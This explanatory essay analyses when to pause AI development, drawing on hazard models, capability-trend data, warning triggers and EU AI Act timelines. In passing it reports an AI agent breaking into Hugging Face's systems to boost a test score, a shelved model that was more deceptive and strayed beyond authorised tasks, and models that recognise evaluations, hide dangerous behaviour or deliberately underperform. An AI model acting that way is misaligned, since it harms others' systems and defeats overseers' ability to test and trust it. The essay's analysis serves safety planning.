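A smaller danger reduces the benefits and the hazards of a pause in the same proportion, so the best starting date stays the same but the pause achieves less. If the pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as in Gan's first case, a 25 percent risk falls to about 3 percent, a 10 percent risk to 1.2 percent and a 5 percent risk to 0.6 percent. The pause delays every new capability by a year in each case, but it lowers a 5 percent risk by only about 4 points, compared with 60 points for a 75 percent risk.

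### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability.

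It listed four options. Companies could temporarily pause capability work and use all their compute to serve customers. They could reserve minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. They could do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Or the government could cap each company's risk at, say, 1 percent a month.

A regulator who caps risk would also like to limit the delay, since a rival might use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator can promise both that the combined monthly hazard from three companies will not exceed 0.049 and that no capability will be delayed by more than 12 months.

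Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing the hazard down to the ceiling takes nearly six halvings. With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the learning takes at least 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

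In Gan's own solution, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path with an eighth of its compute and puts everything left over into safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. This works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a workable policy exists.

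These limits stay the same at lower risk levels. Gan repeated the calculation for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, with correspondingly lower ceilings of 0.010, 0.0037 and 0.0018 a month. The required productivity was 0.57 and 0.69 each time. It depends on how far the final model's hazard has to fall relative to the ceiling, and that ratio doesn't change. So someone who thinks the danger is small can't assume that a strict limit would be easy to meet.

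A ceiling can also change how long a pause should last and when it should start. With the simple 12-month pause that cuts risk to 15 percent, the laboratory still exceeds the 0.049 ceiling near the end of the takeoff. The pause would have to last about 17 months to prevent that. If the ceiling is instead 0.15, productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 meet the ceiling. After an earlier pause, too little knowledge survives to protect the last models, and a later pause starts after the laboratory has already exceeded the ceiling.

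### Taking the compute from customers

Delaying for a year is a large sacrifice, but a laboratory can gain some protection without any delay by reducing service to its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) lets a regulator take up to 11.5 percent of the value of the services customers would have received during the takeoff, which is worth about two months of service. Taking the full amount at a constant rate would raise the safety share of compute from 5 to nearly 15 percent and lower the customers' share from 45 to 35 percent.

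It is better to take more of the pause early. Knowledge gained in the first months helps protect against nearly all the danger, and customers lose less then because the models serving them are still relatively weak. With more of the pause taken early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller, and no new capability is delayed. Gan also tested rules that slow capability research, and the best of them lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The argument for pausing early weakens if safety research becomes much more productive during the takeoff.

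Whether customers should be the ones to give up compute depends on how much they can use when the takeoff ends. In the main scenario, customers immediately get all the compute that capability research no longer needs, so they lose a lot if slower research delays the end of the takeoff. If they could use less than about 64 percent of all compute by then, taking chips from capability research instead would cause a smaller loss.

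The answer also depends on how much of its compute the laboratory already uses for capability research. Gan assumes half, and finds that the answer reverses above 64 percent. According to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from these figures that capability research is the better source of compute, even if customers could use every chip that capability research gave up. The case for protecting capability research is therefore weak for at least one company.

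### When slowness itself adds danger

All these gains come from learning. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down may only lengthen the time people spend near dangerous systems. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Phil Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, studies this problem using much the same split between state and step hazard. Gan summarises their result as showing that faster technological development can lower the total risk when standing still isn't safe. An earlier version by Aschenbrenner describes a "time of perils", in which a society can build doomsday technology but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first.

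Gan applied the same accounting to the pacing proposals, setting the productivity of safety research to zero. A rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of compute stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. This doesn't change the step hazard but adds a year of state hazard, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 80 percent. Making researchers use old models raises it to 92 percent, because that rule slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

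Pausing for the first 12 months lowers the probability to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything during the pause. The pause adds only 0.03 of cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly safe. Meanwhile the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing, and after the pause it uses them to pass through the dangerous stages faster, which reduces cumulative hazard by 0.20. The advantage disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8.

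That result assumes an advance is equally risky whether it takes a week or a month. If hurried advances are more dangerous, the burst of speed after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement could create a *compute overhang*, in which chips pile up unused while the agreement lasts and a very fast takeoff follows when it ends.

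Risk ceilings have a related weakness. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumed, the laboratory has to advance so slowly to stay under the limit that it needs 52 months of delay. The total risk then rises from 75 to 95 percent, because a lower hazard that lasts for years can add up to more danger. Under the same conditions, an early pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by about 20 points. An early pause is therefore the safer choice for a regulator who doubts that safety research works well, provided the research has some effect and the pause comes before the models are dangerous.

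### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Most people alive today have about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured diseases and ageing, Bostrom estimates that they could expect about 1,400 years, which is what a constant death rate like that of a healthy 20-year-old would give. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

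(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below 33 percent.

The better question is how long to wait for safer systems. In the simplest version of the model, people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before launch and m₁ of 0.07 percent a year afterwards. The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The best time to launch is

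t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if that comes out negative. This is the same as waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The second column of the table gives that level, and the others give the delays that Bostrom calculated.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
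|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, waiting a year lowers a 50 percent risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 percent of people die that year. If it falls by 90 percent a year, waiting is well worth it, but nearly all the risk is gone within two years. Long waits make sense between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish soon.

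The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before changes the best wait from none to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

A second version of the model adds the pause. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and the risk might fall by 5 percent a year. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom supposes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve, before progress slows again. Those 16 months cut the risk by almost half, compared with about 6 percent for the same time spent before AGI.

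If AGI is five years away, the best pause after it arrives is about 9 months for a starting risk of 20 percent, 16 months for 50 percent and just over two years for 80 percent. If people could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best choice at starting risks of 20 or 50 percent would be to reach it immediately and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

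Adjusting a pause in response to test results can work better than fixing its length in advance. In another version, where nobody knows the system's true risk and dangerous systems fail tests more often, the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. Testing shortens the average wait in some cases and lengthens it in others. Its value depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

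### Why the two models disagree

Learning starts at a similar speed in the two models. In Bostrom's example, nearly four months of intense work on a finished system cuts the risk by about 30 percent, and in Gan's, the same period of ordinary safety research cuts later hazards by 27 percent.

The two models differ much more about when the danger arises. In Bostrom's basic model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so researchers can study the finished system for a year without risking one, though people continue to die of other causes. In Gan's model, systems can escape control during development, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Even with the knowledge that a laboratory gains at full speed, just operating the final model carries a hazard of 0.60 a month, or a monthly probability of about 45 percent. Pausing at that point would be far too dangerous. Bostrom's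 plan therefore requires that developers can contain a system they don't yet trust.

Part of the disagreement may only be about the meaning of AGI, which Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined. If the term covers an AI that fully automates software engineering, then pausing at AGI means pausing at the start of Gan's takeoff, as Gan recommends. If it means a system that already beats top experts at nearly everything, the two recommended pauses are about 18 months apart.

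Bostrom and Gan also count different losses. Bostrom considers only people who are alive now, so he counts human extinction only as the deaths of everyone living. Gan calculates the best date by minimising the probability of catastrophe and ignores deaths from disease. Someone who cares about future generations would accept a longer delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

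In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a background hazard that accumulates while people wait. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose a launch this year would have a 90 percent chance of going well, and another year of work would add 0.9 percentage points. That is a proportional improvement of 1 percent, so waiting is worthwhile only if the background hazard is below 1 percent a year. Gan's comparison of mA with w follows the same logic.

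If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's model, with its 2.5 percent yearly death rate, gives a wait of 8 months. If the background hazard includes only threats to humanity as a whole and amounts to 1 percent a year, Binder's condition gives a wait of about 8 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it gives 29 years. The technical assumptions are identical, so people can disagree about whether to wait months or decades solely because they differ on whose lives to count.

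Interests differ even among people alive today. The old and the seriously ill gain most from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds.

### Six weeks in practice

Bostrom warns that a real pause could go wrong in ways these models leave out. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help. Development may move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. A temporary ban may become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

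Companies have tried short pauses of this kind. In July 2026 an AI agent trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026). Altman said afterwards that society might need slower development to have time to prepare for new capabilities.

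Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but not enough. He wanted all the leading companies to adopt predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, and to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls. This last demand is close to Gan's main point, since a pause without safety work achieves little.

Dario Amodei argued in his first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, in September, that slower progress could allow a year or two for alignment, testing and research into how models work inside. In the second, on November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted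 the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety-related work.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay applies to one training run at one company, so it probably slows the frontier by much less than six weeks.

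Gan's equations imply, as a rough estimate, that stopping all development for six weeks at the start of the takeoff would have lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 71 percent if safety research had continued at its usual rate. Moving all the research compute to safety during the stop would have lowered it to about 66 percent.

Anthropic's delay can do some good even if it hardly slows the frontier. Better security lasts after training resumes, and the employees who changed jobs can keep producing safety research. Extra safety compute similarly helps without a delay in Gan's second paper. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much the security improvements or the job changes have achieved.

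A pause as long as Gan's would last longer than one company's lead over its competitors. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and one American company's lead over another at a few months. A company that stopped alone for a year would spend most of that year behind its competitors, and its safety research would protect people only if those competitors used it.

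## Whether warnings come early enough to act on

Hanson and others who advise waiting expect some warning before the danger arrives. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes early enough to act on. In the worked example, a safety programme costs C = 100, the harm is B = 300 and the danger is real with probability p = 0.5. A funder who waits and gets no usable warning spends nothing and prevents nothing, so waiting is worth

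q × p(rB − C)

If late action can still prevent 80 percent of the harm (r = 0.8), waiting is worth 70q. Acting now is worth 50, so waiting is better only if q exceeds about 0.71.

| Share of the harm that late action can prevent (r) | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.91 |
| 65% | Never |

Even cheap preparation depends on getting a warning. The earlier plan of spending 10 to raise r to 0.9 is worth 85q − 10, so it too beats acting now only if q exceeds 0.71. A funder can accept less reliable warnings when the disaster is unlikely. With a harm of 3,000, a probability of 5 percent and r = 0.8, waiting is better if q exceeds 0.43.

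Nobody has measured q for AI. The best evidence is how well people have judged AI progress so far and how they responded to warnings.

### A trend that sped up

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models on 170 tasks that take people between a second and 30 hours. They found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019.

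That figure held up when METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. On the old trend, models would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, so anyone who planned by it had 13 months less than they expected.

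Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because the 2026 figure uses a new and harder set. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need changes the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but individual horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the 27-hour estimate is too high by that factor, the horizon is still almost 12 hours.

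Doublings of an AI time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A planner who gave more weight to recent models would have come closer. The table starts from one hour in March 2025 and applies four of METR's doubling times.

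| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
| 2024 only, original tasks | 143 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, enlarged tasks | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024, enlarged tasks | 89 days | About 115 hours |

METR calculated the last two rows in January 2026, so they benefit from some hindsight. The second uses only models from 2024 or earlier, and Kwa and colleagues had already noted that progress might have sped up that year. So there was a warning, but it rested on few models, and a forecast using the shortest doubling time would have been far too high.

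METR researcher Ajeya Cotra allowed for faster growth in a January 2026 forecast. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, and the best model at the time was at about five. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. That model's confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours, on different tasks, is close to her original median.

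Such wide intervals appear when models can do nearly all the tasks in a test. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people try each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and cost over a million dollars.

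The new tasks METR published in November restored some of the range. They also include work that requires judgement, which is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Warnings about such skills will depend more on human opinion and less on automatic scores.

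### Two measures that disagree

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it did in more than five years before.

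Anyone who had watched only loss would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the two models score about the same, although almost three years separate them. In those years OpenAI made most of its gains in later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. The time horizon on METR's tasks, which measures how long a task a model can complete, rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to more than three and a half hours for GPT-5.

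People also disagree about what caused the bend. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly a one-off and should flatten, but if AI is doing more and more of the research, the fall may continue or get steeper. Both explanations fit the current data, and a planner may not be able to tell which is right until well into 2027.

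The bend could also be partly an effect of measurement, a concern Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that the sample of text was small. Two broad indices of capability show no such bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a METR note of 5 December offers another hypothesis for this difference, which is that models vary in how well they use long written answers.

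Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better.

### Why acceleration shows up late

The most worrying explanation for faster progress is that AI is speeding up AI research, the feedback loop behind a takeoff. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress suggests that this loop has already begun. In its early stages, the loop looks almost the same as steady growth.

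Suppose two trends both start at one hour. One doubles every seven months. The other also takes seven months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

| Months since the start | Steady trend | Accelerating trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 hours | 9 hours |
| 40 | 52 hours | 260 hours |
| 60 | 380 hours | 370,000 hours |

After 20 months, the two trends differ by about a quarter, far less than the possible error in a single horizon estimate. After 40 months the difference is obvious, but the accelerating trend has only 30 months left before its doublings become too short for the formula to work. A planner who waits for statistical proof of acceleration uses up more than half of the available time.

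The feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), could also weaken even if it is real. Cotra notes that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to keep progress at its new speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but outsiders can't check that finding because of Anthropic's redactions.

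### Eight months' notice in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

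The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, someone who began a year-long defence project in response to the April result would have been about two-thirds of the way through when the models compromised the hardest network.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on that network, so testers could not have predicted the later result from the success rate. This is common when a test counts only complete success. Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it completes the attack in only 4 percent of attempts. At 99 percent per step, it completes the attack in 74 percent. Testers can see improvement much earlier if they count the steps completed.

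### Warnings that people used

Gradual progress has also produced warnings that developers acted on. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety said the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

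This is good evidence that tests can find problems before release and that a company will sometimes give up a product because of them. The sacrifice was short, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case is weaker evidence for deferring safety work in general, because cancelling a release takes almost no lead time, while training specialists takes far longer than a month's warning allows.

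There may also be more time than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

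METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear success criteria and require no prior knowledge of the project. If the danger requires AI to manage long, messy work, Naam's comparison is a reason to expect more warning. It is less reassuring about hacking, where the skill is narrow, success is easy to check and the institute's tests show rapid gains.

### The evidence dilemma

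Governments face a version of the funder's choice. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, called it the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but one that waits for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden advance.

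The first edition described two approaches that might ease the dilemma. Under one, a safety measure agreed in advance takes effect when new evidence of danger appears. Under the other, a developer has to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. The difference matters most when the evidence is missing, because development then continues under the first approach and an undetected danger can do its full damage. Under the second, the model stays unreleased, and society loses its benefits if it was harmless.

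According to the second edition, published in February 2026, the dilemma remains because capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. But it also says that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting without a clear warning in this way raises q, but it also leads to more precautions that prove unnecessary.

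### Setting a trigger

A *trigger* is an observation fixed in advance that is meant to start a safety measure. Developers often use triggers in *if-then commitments*, promises that if a model shows a certain ability, the company will put a certain safeguard in place or stop. To be useful, the trigger has to fire before the harm by at least the full lead time of the response. For a measure that doubles every d months and a response that takes L months, this means

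trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose the danger begins when models can do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach this point between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the length of tasks AI can do starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027. The table shows how early the trigger has to fire on the old trend and on the new one.

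| Lead time of the response | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 124 hours | 94 hours |
| 1 year | 51 hours | 17 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 1.6 hours |

Suppose a planner needs a year to respond and sets the trigger at 51 hours. At the faster pace, the trigger fires in about March 2027 and the danger arrives six months later, when the response is only half finished. A trigger at 17 hours would already have fired. For a response that takes two years, the right trigger was 1.6 hours, which OpenAI's o3 model passed in April 2025.

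Planners should therefore set the trigger for the fast case, even if they think a slower one is more likely. If progress returns to its old pace, a trigger at 17 hours will start the work 23 months before the danger instead of 12. Starting eleven months early is a small burden if the work is a small team with a plan, but a large one if it is a halt in development, so one trigger should not start both. Late triggers are especially risky in a takeoff like Gan's, where most of the hazard falls in the last months.

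Measuring risks and deciding how to respond also use up lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, may publish the results much later and doesn't evaluate every release. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold between yearly reviews. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching several indicators at once and looking for sudden jumps as well as trends.

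Two proposed triggers are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are meant to make planners reconsider how much time they have. If planners then need months to choose a response, these thresholds are probably too high for the response to start in time.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed a shared if-then commitment based on pretraining loss. Laboratories would agree on loss limits and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss data and welcomed work on shared measures, but noted that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training. A limit on loss would hardly have restrained OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but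 it would have done so in 2026, when loss began to fall quickly.

Training compute is another possible trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The limits are low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Inspectors can check compute before training starts, so the warning comes early. However, a fixed limit allows stronger models every year as training methods improve.

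### False alarms and ignored alarms

A trigger that fires easily will sometimes fire when there is no danger. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when there is no danger. With r = 0.8, waiting is worth 70q − 50f. If a trigger catches 90 percent of real dangers (q = 0.9) and never fires falsely (f = 0), waiting is worth 63. If it also fires in 30 percent of the cases without danger (f = 0.3), waiting is worth 48, slightly less than acting now.

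Making the trigger more sensitive is still worthwhile if false alarms rise by less than 1.4 percentage points for each point added to q. A staged response makes false alarms less expensive. If people discover the mistake after spending 20 instead of 100, waiting is worth 60 with the same trigger.

People may also ignore a true alarm. If a warning has a 90 percent chance of coming in time, but decision-makers act on it only three times out of four, the effective q is 0.68 and acting now is better. Previous false alarms make people more likely to ignore a true one, as Hanson fears. A vague trigger also makes inaction more likely, because a company that would lose money by responding can argue that the trigger hasn't fired.

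Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if capabilities are advancing, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR estimates the speed-up at about 1.3 to 3 times, so the data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It would have been easier to agree on who decides, and on what happens when the range includes the threshold, before the answer affected anyone's plans.

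A response also has to be ready when leaders want one. Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of their treaty for this reason, although they accept that the political will is missing. They add that a halt becomes harder to monitor with delay, as AI chips spread and AI begins to improve itself. If so, r in the worked example would fall while people waited for the alarm.

The most troubling failure is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report finds that models do this more often than before, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it. If 30 percent of dangerous models recognise the test and hide the problem, q falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Better behaviour in later versions could mean that the models are safer or just better at spotting tests.

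Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR searches its results for runs where a model exploited the scoring, and several people check the suspicious ones. But reviewers can catch a model that scores too well more easily than one that deliberately fails. A trigger based on training compute avoids both problems, since a model's behaviour during a test can't change how much compute its developer used to train it.

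## How long laws and institutions take to build

A trigger is useful only if somebody has the legal power and the staff to respond when it fires, and both can take years to build. The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can easily steer a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

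Collingridge gave the example of the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Its members were well placed to shape the new technology, but they had no evidence about smog or congestion.

Early on, the dilemma is what Ord calls nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling far in advance which work will help. Later, the problem is that the recoverable share, r, falls as people come to depend on the technology. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could easily correct later. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

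### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long the legal work can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The table gives the main dates since then, mostly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

| Date | What begins | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 3 years 9 months |
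| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and negotiations took the next three years. In that time, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The Commission gained the power to enforce that chapter three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. This would probably have taken longer if no bill had been under way, so starting a law early can help even when its drafters can't foresee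 what it will need to cover.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, companies had duties under the EU AI Act but the Commission could not yet fine them, which gave companies time to adjust. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must now address risks including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

The high-risk duties, by contrast, ran late because the *harmonised standards* they depend on were not ready. These are technical documents that spell out how to meet a general legal requirement, and the law presumes that a company following them complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after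 the request, and the rest were still in development.

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that late standards and slow progress by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

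Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks there is a more basic problem than lateness, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She says the EU has only given itself more time. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act entered into force, and the first was still 18 months late. A supporter of early action might argue that the standards bodies should have started sooner, but part of the delay may have come from not knowing what to require, which an earlier start wouldn't have fixed.

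The postponed duties cover systems that sort job applications, score exams or assist in surgery, to take three examples from the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The rules for the most advanced models kept their date, so the postponement has little bearing on catastrophic risks. Those rules could still run into the same difficulty, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first standard again took 41 months, that standard would appear in June 2030. In the meantime companies can follow a code of practice, but this doesn't give them the presumption of compliance.

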